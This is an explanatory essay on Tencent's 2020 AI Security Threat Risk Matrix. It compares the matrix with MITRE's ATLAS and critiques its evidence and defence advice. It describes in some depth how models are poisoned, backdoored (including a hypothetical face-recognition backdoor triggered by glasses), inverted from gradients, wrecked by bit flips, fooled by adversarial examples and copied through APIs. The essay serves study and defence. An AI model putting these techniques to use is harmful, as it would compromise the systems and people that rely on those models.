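# Tencent's AI Security Threat Risk Matrix

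## What is the matrix, who made it and what was it for?

The AI Security Threat Risk Matrix (AI安全威胁风险矩阵) is a catalogue of ways to attack artificial intelligence systems. Two teams at Tencent, the Chinese internet company that runs the messaging service WeChat, wrote it, most likely in the second half of 2020. A one-page table names the attacks, and a report explains each one, usually with some advice on defence. The table arranges the attacks by stage in a model's life, from the computers on which engineers build it to its use by the public. An English version of the report, by Wu, Fan, Zhang and colleagues, is on the software-sharing site GitHub under the title *AISecMatrix*.

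The matrix covers what an attacker can do to an AI system. It doesn't cover people who use AI to harm others, or models that go wrong with no attacker involved.

### Some machine-learning background

Most of the systems in the matrix are neural networks. A model of this kind is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "stop sign". The output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights with a training program, which feeds the model labelled examples and measures the error in each answer. The program then works out which direction to move every weight to reduce the error (the gradient) and moves each one slightly. After many rounds, the engineers save the weights in a file and start using the model. Running the trained model on new inputs is called inference. Customers often reach the model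 through an API, an interface that accepts an input over the internet and returns the answer.

An attacker can interfere at any of these points. Training relies on software frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which according to Wu and colleagues interact with hundreds of third-party libraries, and a bug in one of those libraries can let an intruder run their own code. Such bugs are a familiar security problem, but data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, is less familiar. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* gives the example of an insider who labels images for a model that detects abuse. If that person mislabels some of them, deliberately or by mistake, the model's ability to recognise certain kinds of abuse changes. Data poisoning of this kind requires no break-in and leaves no bug in the program. The fault is hard to find by inspection because it is in the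 model's weights, which are only numbers.

How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and structure (the number and kind of its layers and how they connect). The attacker can then use much the same mathematics as in training to compute which small changes to an image will push the model towards a wrong answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the weights nor the structure and can only send inputs through the API and study the outputs.

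Wu and colleagues consider the black-box attack closer to real conditions. Against a face-comparison model, however, they write that an attacker usually needs thousands of queries to find an alteration people will not see, and the service's operator can easily defend against that much traffic. They expected the danger to real systems to become serious if researchers cut the number to below a hundred. Attackers can also avoid the need for so many queries by building a substitute model, working out the attack on that, and then trying the result on the real target. The report describes this as the usual method for attacks with printed stickers, where the attacker cannot adjust the image pixel by pixel in front of the camera.

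### The format: tactics and techniques

The layout of the table comes from ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques and Common Knowledge), a public catalogue of how hackers break into computer systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue. Each column in such a table represents a tactic and each cell a technique, as The Next Web (2020) explained in its coverage of a later table for machine learning. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point, and a technique is one way of achieving it.

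Suppose someone wants a company's customer records. They email an employee a malicious attachment, so the tactic is initial access and the technique is phishing. The attachment installs a program that copies the passwords on the employee's computer (the tactic of credential access). With a stolen password, the intruder moves on to the database server (lateral movement) and sends the records to a machine outside the company (exfiltration). ATT&CK lists other techniques for each of these steps, so a defender can go through the table cell by cell and ask whether the company would notice each one.

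Wu and colleagues describe the ATT&CK approach as "already relatively mature" in network security, and they adopt its attacker's point of view. This choice was practical because security staff already knew how to read an ATT&CK-style table, whereas most of the research on attacking models was in machine-learning papers that few of them had reason to read.

### The two teams

Tencent AI Lab, which the company set up in Shenzhen in April 2016, does machine-learning research. Six of its members contributed to the report: Baoyuan Wu, Yanbo Fan, Yong Zhang, Yiming Li, Zhifeng Li and Wei Liu. The other team is Zhuque Lab, named after the Vermilion Bird of Chinese mythology. It dates from 2019, belongs to Tencent's Security Platform Department, and says it focuses on practical offence and defence and AI security research. The report lists its six contributors only by account name: vikingli, jifengzhu,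 allenszchen, ucasjhxu, dylandi and xunsu.

In security, "offence and defence" means that staff attack systems with permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. The usual English term is red teaming. In an interview for MITRE, Rodriguez traced it to the "ethical hacker" who exposes weaknesses so that the owner can strengthen the system.

The report doesn't list who wrote which part, but its references give strong hints. The AI Lab researchers had already published on the two families of attack that take up the most space in the report. Yiming Li, Wu and Zhifeng Li had written a 2020 survey of backdoors (hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger), and the report takes its six-way grouping of practical backdoor defences from that survey. Wu, Zhifeng Li and Liu had worked on black-box attacks against face recognition, which may be why the report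 uses a face-comparison model as its example of query counts.

Other entries call more for knowledge of operating systems and networks than of neural networks. They cover malicious containers (packaged programs that run on shared servers), model files that carry hidden commands, and intruders who tamper with a training program while it compiles. One reference for these entries is a post on Tencent's own security blog. Zhuque Lab probably supplied most of this material.

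The report ends with two more logos, those of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. The logos have no accompanying text, and all twelve contributors give Tencent email addresses, so it is unclear what role the two institutions played.

### Names

Tencent has used more than one name for the matrix, so a search for one name will miss pages that use another. Tencent Tech's launch article, *What’s Inside Tencent’s AI Security Attack Matrix?*, has "attack" where the GitHub page has "threat", and Zhuque Lab's website now uses a shorter English name. The website BestHub republished the launch article in condensed form.

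| Name | In English | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| AI安全威胁风险矩阵 | AI Security Threat Risk Matrix | The longest form of the Chinese title |
| AI安全威胁矩阵 | AI Security Threat Matrix | The GitHub page |
| AI安全攻击矩阵 | AI Security Attack Matrix | The launch article |
| AISecMatrix | (a contraction of the above) | The GitHub project |
| AI Threat Matrix | (already English) | Tencent Zhuque Lab's website |

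All five refer to the same framework. The GitHub text adds some confusion because its English reads like a translation from Chinese and its terms are inconsistent. "Counter attack", "confrontation samples" and "anti noise" all relate to what English-speaking researchers call adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an input so that the model produces a wrong output.

### When Tencent released it

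The text suggests that the matrix dates from 2020, though some accounts put it around 2021. Wu and colleagues describe a June 2020 incident in which Microsoft's Azure Security Center warned that attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners on machine-learning clusters. The victims had changed a default setting for convenience, which exposed their control panels to the internet. The most recent datable item in the references is an August 2020 preprint on fooling object detectors, so this version was finished that month at the earliest.

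The evidence for the latest possible date is weaker. None of the references is later than 2020. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) records that Microsoft and MITRE released a comparable table, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, on 22 October 2020, with contributions from 11 organisations. The Tencent report doesn't mention that table, although it does refer readers to Microsoft's April 2020 attack matrix for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. This suggests that the report was written before the October release, since the new table would have been an obvious one to cite. The omission is only indirect evidence, however, and the GitHub page describes the matrix as an "ongoing project", so parts of the text may be older or newer than the rest. The launch is sometimes dated to September 2020, which is consistent with this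 evidence, but the condensed launch article is undated and the month remains unconfirmed.

A difference of a few weeks matters because Tencent has claimed from the beginning that the matrix was the first of its kind. Tencent Tech called it the industry's first, and Tencent Zhuque Lab still presents it as the world's first systematic framework of AI security threats. If the September date is right, Tencent was about a month ahead of Microsoft and MITRE, which would make the claim plausible for tables in the ATT&CK style. It would also mean that the two groups were working at the same time. The claim is much harder to defend if it covers any systematic treatment of attacks on AI, because the AI Lab researchers had themselves just surveyed and classified one family of these attacks.

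### How the teams made it, and for whom

The only account of how the matrix was made is the company's own. According to Tencent Tech, the teams collected thousands of papers and real security incidents, then spent six months refining the framework through several versions until it matched how engineers develop AI. Tencent Tech says the work was difficult because AI systems combine software and hardware in ways that ordinary internet products do not, and because engineers had few precedents to follow. It compares the result to the strategies that players of the computer game Minesweeper develop as they learn where the bombs tend to be.

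These figures come from a launch announcement, and the finished report only partly supports them. Its reference list has 113 numbered items, so the thousands of papers must be those the teams looked through. The report includes only one case where criminals attacked a working system, the cryptocurrency mining of June 2020. The rest of the material is published software bugs and experiments by researchers. The teams may well have reviewed many more incidents than they used, but a reader has no way to check.

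As AI spread into image processing, speech recognition and language processing, Wu and colleagues wanted the people who build and run such systems to weigh security alongside performance. They argue that knowing the techniques helps "AI developers and maintainers" see the risks across the whole life of a system and find remedies for them. The applications they had in mind include face payment, face-controlled entry, speech recognition and machine translation. As an example of what could go wrong, they describe a specially designed sticker that tricks a facial recognition system, which could lead to loss of property or even lives.

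The advice is for the same readers. It consists of steps an engineer could take at a desk, such as checking where a model file comes from before loading it, inspecting the method that sets a network's starting weights, and limiting how many queries a user may send. It offers nothing for legislators and doesn't cover how a company should organise responsibility for security or when it should withhold a model.

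Tencent holds the copyright to the report and offers its contents for general reference only. In a disclaimer, the company tells readers not to act on any of the information without specific professional advice and accepts no responsibility for losses from its use. Such disclaimers are common in corporate publications, though this one is odd in a document full of defence tips. Tencent makes no commitments in the report about its own products, such as testing its models against the listed attacks or publishing the findings.

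## How is the matrix arranged, and how does it differ from MITRE's?

The Tencent matrix has 21 techniques in seven columns, one for each of chapters 2 to 8 of the report. In the table below, an asterisk marks an attack for which the report gives no advice on defence.

| Column | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Environment | Attacks through dependent software; malicious access to Docker containers; hardware backdoors*; supply-chain attacks |
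| Data | Data poisoning; data backdoors |
| Training | Recovery of data from gradients; modification of initial weights; code attacks; training backdoors; attacks on federated training |
| Deployment | Recovery of training data from the finished model*; tampering with model files* |
| Use | Digital adversarial attacks; physical adversarial attacks; model stealing; GPU and CPU memory overflow* |
| Model architecture | Theft of the architecture through queries*; theft through side channels* |
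| Consequences | Wrong predictions; information leakage |

These column names describe what each chapter covers and may not match Tencent's wording. The names of the four techniques under deployment and model architecture are also descriptive and may not match, because the contents list on the GitHub page includes only the other 17.

A supply-chain attack reaches victims through something they download or buy, such as a ready-made model. In federated training, which the report calls "non-centralized scenarios", several organisations train one model together while each keeps its own data. A side channel is a physical trace of a calculation, such as the time or power it takes, that an attacker can use to work out what the computer is doing.

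The two entries under consequences are outcomes of the other entries, so the matrix contains 19 attacks. Wu and colleagues advise on how to defend against 13 of them.

### Columns that follow the developer

MITRE's current knowledge base for AI, *ATLAS* (2020), grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and keeps ATT&CK's attacker goals as the columns of its table. It defines nearly every column by what the adversary is trying to do, such as keep a foothold in the system (persistence) or steal account names and passwords (credential access). Of the 16 columns in the 2026 release, 14 link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access and AI attack staging (preparing an attack on a particular model).

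Most of Tencent's columns group attacks by when they happen in the developer's work, not by the attacker's goal. The training column, for example, includes attacks that interfere with training to plant a backdoor, to waste the victim's computing budget or to recover private data.

Model architecture is an odd column because it is neither a goal nor a stage. It lists two ways to work out a network's structure, by querying the model or by monitoring the memory cache of a computer that the attacker and victim share. Both could go in the use column with model stealing. The consequences column is the closest to ATT&CK, since wrong predictions and information leakage correspond roughly to MITRE's impact and exfiltration columns.

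Tencent's matrix can put a whole break-in into one cell. In the entry on Docker, a program for running containers, Wu and colleagues describe attackers who use search engines such as Shodan to find machine-learning clusters exposed to the internet. The attackers enter through the control panel, load a container image containing malicious code, and then deploy more containers to extend their access. In ATLAS, these steps would fall under reconnaissance, initial access, execution and lateral movement, and a defender could check for each one separately.

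The same entry cites Microsoft's Kubernetes matrix, so the Tencent teams knew of a recent attempt to adapt an attack matrix to one technology. But they cite it only for its advice on containers, not as a model for their own columns.

The choice suits the intended readers. Microsoft presented the October 2020 table as a framework for security teams, who need to follow an intruder from one step to the next. Tencent wrote for developers and maintainers. Someone who prepares training data can go straight to the data column and ignore most of the rest.

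### The same backdoor in five places

The drawback is repetition, because an attack that can enter at several stages needs a cell at each of them. Backdoors appear in at least five:

- under hardware, where someone alters a component of the chip that runs the model
- under data, where someone adds training examples that contain the trigger
- under training, where a dishonest computing platform does the same to a customer's data
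- under federated training, where one participant poisons its own share
- under deployment, where an intruder edits the weights in the saved file.

The entry on memory overflow also mentions backdoors. For defences against a dishonest training platform, the report just refers the reader back to the data chapter.

Wu and colleagues even describe one result twice, under hardware and under deployment, and credit a different paper each time. The attack ruined an image classifier that had been 70% accurate by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits.

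Some of this repetition is useful, because the five backdoors involve different culprits (a chip supplier, a data supplier, a cloud platform, a research partner and an intruder) and a company may deal with only two or three of them. But a reader who wants everything on backdoors has to gather it from four chapters. MITRE's arrangement has some of the same problem, since poisoning appears in ATLAS under both persistence and AI attack staging.

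### An invented case

Suppose a company wants face recognition for its office doors and downloads a pretrained model published by an attacker. During training, the attacker labelled every photograph of someone in a certain pair of glasses as "administrator". The attacker also hid a command in the model file, and the command runs when an engineer loads the file. The table below shows where each step would probably go in the two frameworks.

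| Step | Tencent's column | ATLAS column |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker trains the model on the mislabelled photographs | Data | Resource development; AI attack staging |
| The company downloads the model | Environment | Initial access |
| An engineer loads the file and the hidden command runs | Environment or deployment | Execution |
| The backdoor stays in the model after installation | No separate entry | Persistence |
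| The attacker walks up to the camera in the glasses | Use, though the report explains triggers under data | AI model access |
| The door opens | Consequences | Impact |

The attack starts in Tencent's second column and moves back to the first, because the columns follow a developer who builds a model from scratch, whereas the company in this example took over a finished one. An engineer who checked only the company's data would miss the backdoor, because the poisoned photographs never left the attacker's computer. The report warns about this risk in the environment column, where it advises readers to make sure they can trust the source of a model file.

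In Tencent's table, the backdoor would instead belong under training if the company had sent its own photographs to a dishonest training platform, or under deployment if an intruder had edited the finished file on the company's server. The model architecture column doesn't apply here, since an attacker who built the model already knows its structure.

### Three maturity labels

Tencent Tech wrote at the launch that the matrix sorts attacks into "well-established", "research-in-progress" and "potential threat". The launch article doesn't specify which attacks belong in which group, and the report's chapters don't use the labels. But the chapters often describe how far research had progressed, which is enough to suggest an example of each.

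Attacks through dependent software are probably well established. The report says attackers can carry them out with traditional techniques, and its closing summary lists them among the "common attacks".

Black-box data poisoning, where the attacker doesn't know the victim's model, seems to be research in progress. Wu and colleagues consider the white-box version "relatively complete" but the black-box version a problem still worth studying. If the table gives data poisoning a single label, readers won't see this large difference between the two versions.

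Memory overflow on a graphics processor is a likely potential threat. An attacker would overrun the memory set aside for an image and overwrite the model stored next to it. For this attack, the report cites a hobby-style GitHub project on hacking neural networks but no incident. Memory overflow is also one of the six attacks with asterisks in the first table. The report describes research on all six as new or at an early stage, so the advice seems to be missing because defences were not yet known.

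The labels are a poor guide to danger, because an attack can be practical before academics take much interest in it. Wu and colleagues say researchers seldom discussed tampering with model files, although it was "directly effective in actual scenes". A company that put off defending against attacks outside the well-established group might leave its model files unprotected.

ATLAS now grades its techniques too, as "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". These grades seem to show how close an attack has come to real use, which is probably more helpful to a defender than a measure of academic progress. In the 2026 release, for instance, MITRE grades collecting a victim's publicly available models and data as realized, but searching journals and conference papers for a victim's methods as only feasible.

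### The October 2020 table and its successor

The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix started with a narrower scope. Its guidance page, *Things to keep in mind before you use the framework*, calls the table a "first cut attempt" and limits it to known attacks. The page prescribes no definitive defences, though discussions were already under way about whether to add best practices later. The table also did not rank the risks.

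Tencent did more on each of these points by including potential threats, giving advice and grading maturity. Including potential threats was an advantage in 2020 because few attacks on working AI systems were on record, so a table of known attacks was bound to leave out much of what researchers expected. Microsoft noted in its October announcement that CVE, the public register of software flaws, had that year received its first entry for a machine-learning component of a commercial system. But Tencent's table also puts speculative attacks next to ones that criminals can carry out today, so readers depend heavily on the labels to tell them apart.

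The October table, the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, covered case studies better than Tencent's report. Its separate page for them included the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, and a misconfiguration at the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Others covered the replication of the language model GPT-2, an evasion of the email-security company Proofpoint and a red-team exercise at Microsoft. A case study can show how an attacker combines several techniques, which a table of separate cells cannot. Tencent's report describes the cryptocurrency mining of June 2020 in its Docker entry but doesn't trace it across the columns.

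The gap has since widened. Trend Micro, a security company that contributed a case study, counted 31 case studies accepted by MITRE between 2020 and 2025. It also noted that its study was in a standard machine-readable format, so defenders could load it into tools that already work with ATT&CK.

Every technique in MITRE's ATLAS has a permanent code, such as AML.T0002 for acquiring public AI artifacts, and narrower versions of a technique have their own codes. An incident report can cite the code, and the reference will still work after MITRE renames or moves the technique. Tencent's techniques have only section numbers. If Tencent inserted a new attack before data backdoors, which is section 3.2, every later section number in that chapter would change.

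The two matrices also differ greatly in upkeep. According to Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か?* (2025), a Japanese guide to the framework, ATLAS had 15 tactics and 68 techniques in April 2025. MITRE added lateral movement as a sixteenth tactic that October, noting that AI agents may be valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Release 2026.07 gives creation and modification dates for each entry, and many techniques changed in May 2026.

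Tencent's English text has no version number, and its references stop in 2020. The posts on Zhuque Lab's current home page, including Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Vghost*, cover flaws in the Linux operating system and the security of AI agents, and none announces a new edition of the matrix. This is weak evidence that no newer edition exists, since a lab chooses what to feature on its home page. Either way, the GitHub text is best read as a description of the field in 2020.

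### Was it the first?

The broader of Tencent's two claims, that of Tencent Zhuque Lab to the world's first systematic framework, doesn't survive a look at earlier catalogues.

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (November 2019), Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues divided failures into intentional ones, which an attacker causes, and unintentional ones. They described attackers who want to steal a model's algorithm, infer its private training data or make it misclassify, which are much the same outcomes as in Tencent's consequences column. The list had 11 intentional failures, according to *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), and went beyond academic concerns to include problems of deployment and environment. Kumar and colleagues didn't present it as the first such list, and they referred readers to older taxonomies of attacks.

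The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a security engineering group, followed in January 2020. BIML (2020) systematically examined the components of a generic machine-learning system and their interactions, and counted 78 risks. It organised these by part of the system, which is similar to Tencent's organisation by stage of work. But BIML wrote for engineers designing a system and did not use an ATT&CK-style table like Tencent's.

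The claim is stronger if it means the first ATT&CK-style table of attacks on AI, but it then depends on the unconfirmed September date. According to a speaker biography, a security researcher known as nEINEI led the matrix to completion in 2020. The biography also repeats the phrase "industry's first" but gives no month.

Even if Tencent released its matrix in September, it would have had only a small lead. A draft of the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), dated 29 September, already states the aim of putting attacks on machine learning into "an ATT&CK-style framework" and lists both the matrix and the case studies in its table of contents. The two groups could have developed their matrices independently.

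The answer also depends on what counts as an ATT&CK-style table. Tencent was probably first by a few weeks if a grid of techniques seen from the attacker's side is enough. If the columns must be attackers' goals, the October table has the better claim to being first, regardless of which month Tencent released its matrix.

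## Which attacks does it describe, and how good are its evidence and advice?

Apart from the cryptocurrency mining of June 2020, most of the evidence in the Tencent matrix comes from laboratory experiments, usually with programs that classify photographs. A company that runs a different kind of system has to guess how far the results apply to it.

### Why ordinary software security is included

The attackers in the mining case wanted processor time, so they broke into clusters running Kubeflow, a tool for running machine-learning jobs on Kubernetes. Wu and colleagues note that the power of machine-learning computers attracts such attackers. They got in through an exposed control panel and needed no knowledge of neural networks.

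An intruder with that much access may also reach the training data and the code, and someone who can rewrite the training data has little need for a clever attack on the model. This is a good reason to include ordinary software flaws in a catalogue of attacks on AI. Such flaws were also common. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI Security Framework"), counted 37 published vulnerabilities in TensorFlow alone. The problem has persisted in newer software. A later scan of thousands of projects that use MCP, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, found over 4,000 AI security risks and coding flaws, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *All Articles* page.

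The advice in the Kubeflow entry is thin. Apart from the reference to Microsoft's Kubernetes matrix, its only advice to developers is to learn how people use and defend containers. The obvious lesson of the incident, to keep the control panel off the public internet, appears only in the description of the attack.

### Data poisoning

Companies often build an image classifier by transfer learning. They take a network someone else has trained, which turns each picture into a list of numbers (its features). They then train only a small final layer to sort those lists into categories.

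Suppose an attacker wants one particular photograph of a frog to come out as "ship". The attacker takes five photographs of ships and changes their pixels slightly, until their features surround those of the frog. A person who checks the pictures still sees five ships with the correct label. But the final layer separates categories with flat boundaries, so if it puts all five altered ships on one side, it must also put everything between them on that side. With φ for the features of a picture, the frog is trapped if

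φ(frog) = c₁φ(ship₁) + c₂φ(ship₂) + … + c₅φ(ship₅)

where none of the numbers c is negative and they add up to 1.

Wu and colleagues report that an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can succeed 50% of the time by poisoning 1% of the data. The figure comes from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019). They trained networks on 48,000 small images, then trained the final layer on 500 more, five of which (1%) they had poisoned. They tried the attack on 50 images of frogs, one at a time. It worked close to half the time or more on most of the eight network designs they tested.

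So "1% of the data" was five pictures. The Tencent report also leaves out the conditions that helped the attacker. In the main experiment, the attacker's practice models were trained on the same images as the victim's. The attack could still succeed without any shared images, but it depended heavily on the victim retraining only the final layer. When the victim retrained the whole network, the basic attack almost never worked. A stronger version succeeded more than 60% of the time against designs the attacker had practised on, but performed poorly against GoogLeNet, which was less like them.

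Attackers who know the victim's model do better. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which the Tencent report cites, reported 100% success in a transfer-learning task with dogs and fish. The method in *Bullseye Polytope* (May 2020) raised the success rate of the frog-and-ship attack by about 50% on some victim models. The Tencent report doesn't mention this paper, which appeared a few months before the report's latest reference.

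Later work on language models has cast doubt on measuring this risk by the percentage of training data that is poisoned. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not require more poisoned documents, even though they were trained on far more text. A company that trains on text from the web therefore can't assume that a huge dataset will protect its model from poisoning.

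The report advises readers to be wary of data from unknown sources, run a program that looks for abnormal examples, vary the training images artificially, and avoid transfer learning from fully public models. The last recommendation fits the experiments well, but it is hard for small companies to follow because they often can't build a classifier without a public model. Being wary of unknown sources is less useful against pictures that look normal and have the right labels.

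### Recovering private data from gradients

Federated training lets hospitals build a model together without exchanging patient records, because each sends only a gradient to a central server. But the gradient depends on the training data, and Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that a dishonest server can reconstruct training data from it.

Call the gradient that the server receives g. The server knows the model F and its weights W, since it distributes them. It invents a random picture x′ with a random label y′, computes the gradient they would have produced, and measures the distance from g. It then adjusts the invented picture and label to shrink the distance, and repeats. The goal is to find

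(x\*, y\*) = arg min ‖ ∂ℓ(F(x′, W), y′)/∂W − g ‖²

where ℓ is the model's error and the search runs over all x′ and y′. This is ordinary training turned around, because the weights stay fixed and the data changes. When the two gradients match, the invented picture is usually almost identical to the private one.

Zhu, Liu and Han recovered faces, house numbers and other small images with only a few pixels wrong. They also recovered sentences from a conference website almost word for word within 30 rounds of adjustment. However, the attack worked only when the participant computed its gradient from eight or fewer images, each no larger than 64 by 64 pixels. The researchers also used untrained networks and replaced some components to make the mathematics smoother.

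*iDLG* (2020) simplified the attack by reading the label directly from the gradient. For a single example, the error signal for each category is the probability the model gave it, minus 1 if the category is correct. Only the correct category has a negative signal, so the signs of the last layer's gradient reveal the label before the search for the picture begins.

Wu and colleagues recommend computing each gradient from more examples and adding "a certain amount" of random noise. The first tip is sound, given the limit of eight images. The second is too vague to use, as the tests by Zhu, Liu and Han make clear:

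| Change to the gradient | Model's accuracy | Does it stop the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Noise with variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| Noise with variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| Noise with variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| Rounding to 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | No |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

Adding noise stops the attack only when there is enough of it to greatly reduce the model's accuracy. The Tencent report omits a better defense from the same paper, which is to set the smallest values in the gradient to zero. This stopped the attack once more than about 20% of the values were zero, and earlier work had compressed gradients far more than that without losing accuracy.

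### Tampering with weights and model files

Wu and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that flipping 13 bits ruined an image classifier, but one of them is about hardware trojans. The right source is Rakin, He and Fan's *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019). The attack cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing.

The model stored each weight as an eight-bit integer, in which the first bit counts for −128. Flipping that bit turns a weight of 5 into −123. But most flips do little, and Rakin and colleagues found that 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. To find the damaging bits, their method uses the gradient to identify the most influential bit in each layer, tries each of these flips in turn, keeps the one that increases the error most, and repeats the process.

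A larger network did not help, since attacking ResNet-50 took only 11 flips among 204 million bits. Training the network to tolerate flipped bits did not help either, because other vulnerable bits always remained. But the attacker must know all the weights and be able to change the computer's memory. For changing the memory, Rakin and colleagues suggested Rowhammer, a known way of disturbing memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring ones. They contributed the search for the bits, which they tested in simulation. Two of the matrix's contributors, Baoyuan Wu and Zhifeng Li, later published a weight attack with a limited number of flips. Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024) cite it in *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, which covers models with unrounded weights.

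An attacker can edit a saved model file without manipulating memory. Wei and colleagues credit Tencent with the first demonstration of a backdoor made directly through a model file, at the Chinese security conference XCon in 2020. Until then, attackers had usually planted backdoors by poisoning the training data. Tencent helped write the framework that contains this claim, so the credit isn't independent. The Tencent report cites the XCon talk, by nEINEI, for the claims that changing the weights of chosen neurons can wreck a model and that a model file can download and run a malicious program. It gives no success rate for either attack.

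Later evidence supports the concern about files. In a later talk, nEINEI counted 59 file formats for machine learning, only a few of which had built-in protection. The talk also described a 2021 experiment that hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in the weights of a 178-megabyte image classifier. The classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, and none of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it. In November 2022, a model file with a hidden command appeared on VirusTotal. The command connected only to the computer's own address, which suggests that someone was testing the idea.

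The Tencent report is too pessimistic in offering no defence here. A developer can publish a cryptographic hash of a model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit, and users can compare it before they load the file. This was routine for other software in 2020, and Wei and colleagues included checking model files in their framework that December. Comparing hashes would reveal an intruder's edits to the file on a company's server, but not changes in memory after loading or a backdoor that the publisher put there.

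### Adversarial examples

An adversarial attack alters the input, and Wu and colleagues add that people should not be able to notice the change. For an attacker who knows the model and wants a particular wrong answer t, Zhu, Huang and colleagues write the problem as

δ\* = arg min L(x + δ, t), with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x is the original image, δ is the change to each pixel, and L measures how far the model's answer is from t. The limit ε keeps the change invisible.

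Tiny changes to a photograph can change a model's answer because their effects add up. Suppose a simple linear model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and answers "dog" if the score is above zero. A photograph scores 0.6. The attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1.0 to −0.4, so the model no longer answers "dog". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03.

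Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Rakin and colleagues used this idea to explain their 13-bit result, since a disturbance in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. They also warned that the theory may be too simple for some network designs.

The best-known physical example in the Tencent report is a 2018 experiment by Eykholt and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and light, distance and angle vary, so researchers restrict the pattern to printable colours and search for one that works across many simulated views. Even so, Wu and colleagues write that the effect in the physical world is "usually limited", and a classifier misreading a photograph does not show that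 a car would drive through a junction. Their evidence on speech is even weaker, because most of those attacks required full knowledge of the model.

The advice mixes usable steps with research goals. Limiting API calls is easy, and adversarial training, which adds altered images with correct labels to the training data, was an established method. The suggestion to "design a more robust model structure" only restates the problem. The report also recommends detecting or preprocessing suspicious images, but it does not warn that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken several published defences in 2018. There is still no general solution. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that attackers can still construct inputs that produce the results they choose.

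### Model stealing

A company that sells access to a model through an API also gives customers a way to copy it. A customer can send many inputs, record the answers and train a new model on the pairs. If the API returns precise scores, a linear model with 1,000 weights and one constant can be copied exactly by solving the equations from 1,001 well-chosen inputs. Copying a neural network takes far more queries and gives only an approximation, but the copy may be good enough to compete with the original.

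Wu and colleagues trace the research from a 2016 attack on small models to later work that copied larger ones. They also cite a 2020 paper describing an attack that copied models from well-known commercial platforms at low cost, using adversarial examples to reduce the number of queries. The entry is therefore one of the few with evidence from commercial services, although the attackers were researchers.

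Some of the report's most concrete advice is to limit each user's queries and return only the answer, without details such as probabilities. Wei and colleagues note that the Chinese AI firms iFlytek and SenseTime already capped calls to their speech-recognition services per day and per second. A cap slows down copying through a single account, but a determined attacker can open several accounts.

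Hiding details has turned out to be harder with language models. Many of them write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text is useful to anyone who wants to train a copy. *LLM Risk*, a page by the security company NSFOCUS, describes an August 2026 paper, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, that found a flaw shared by the APIs of three major providers. The providers had encrypted the reasoning, but the researchers could recover it by replaying the encrypted blocks to another model. They stole only reasoning text, so the case bears only on the advice to hide details. That advice still makes sense, but a provider has to check that nothing else in the API exposes what it has hidden.

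### How useful the advice is overall

Some of the best advice concerns federated training. Suppose nine honest participants send updates that raise a weight by 1, and an attacker sends one that lowers it by 100. The average change is −9.1, so the attacker's update outweighs the other nine. Wu and colleagues recommend that the server ignore updates above a set size, clip how much any participant can change, and add a little noise. They also recommend Krum, which discards updates far from the others, but warn that it slows training. An engineer could implement all of this, although a patient attacker could still send small updates that stay under the limit.

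The advice on backdoors is most useful as a reading list. The report gives references for each of the six groups of practical defences but no help in choosing among them. It does explain that methods with a mathematical guarantee usually perform worse in practice than methods without one. The report never gives figures for how well a recommended defence works or what it costs, so a team with a small budget can't tell where to start.

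In four entries, Tencent says that no mature defence exists. This is more honest than inventing one, but partial remedies were sometimes available. For example, a company could make it much harder to steal a model's architecture through a shared memory cache by renting a machine that no one else uses.

### What is missing

The clearest omission for 2020 is membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Researchers had published on this attack by 2017, and Zhu, Liu and Han discuss it in the gradient paper that the Tencent report cites. Wei and colleagues listed it among the known attacks in December 2020. The matrix does cover a harder privacy attack, the recovery of whole training examples.

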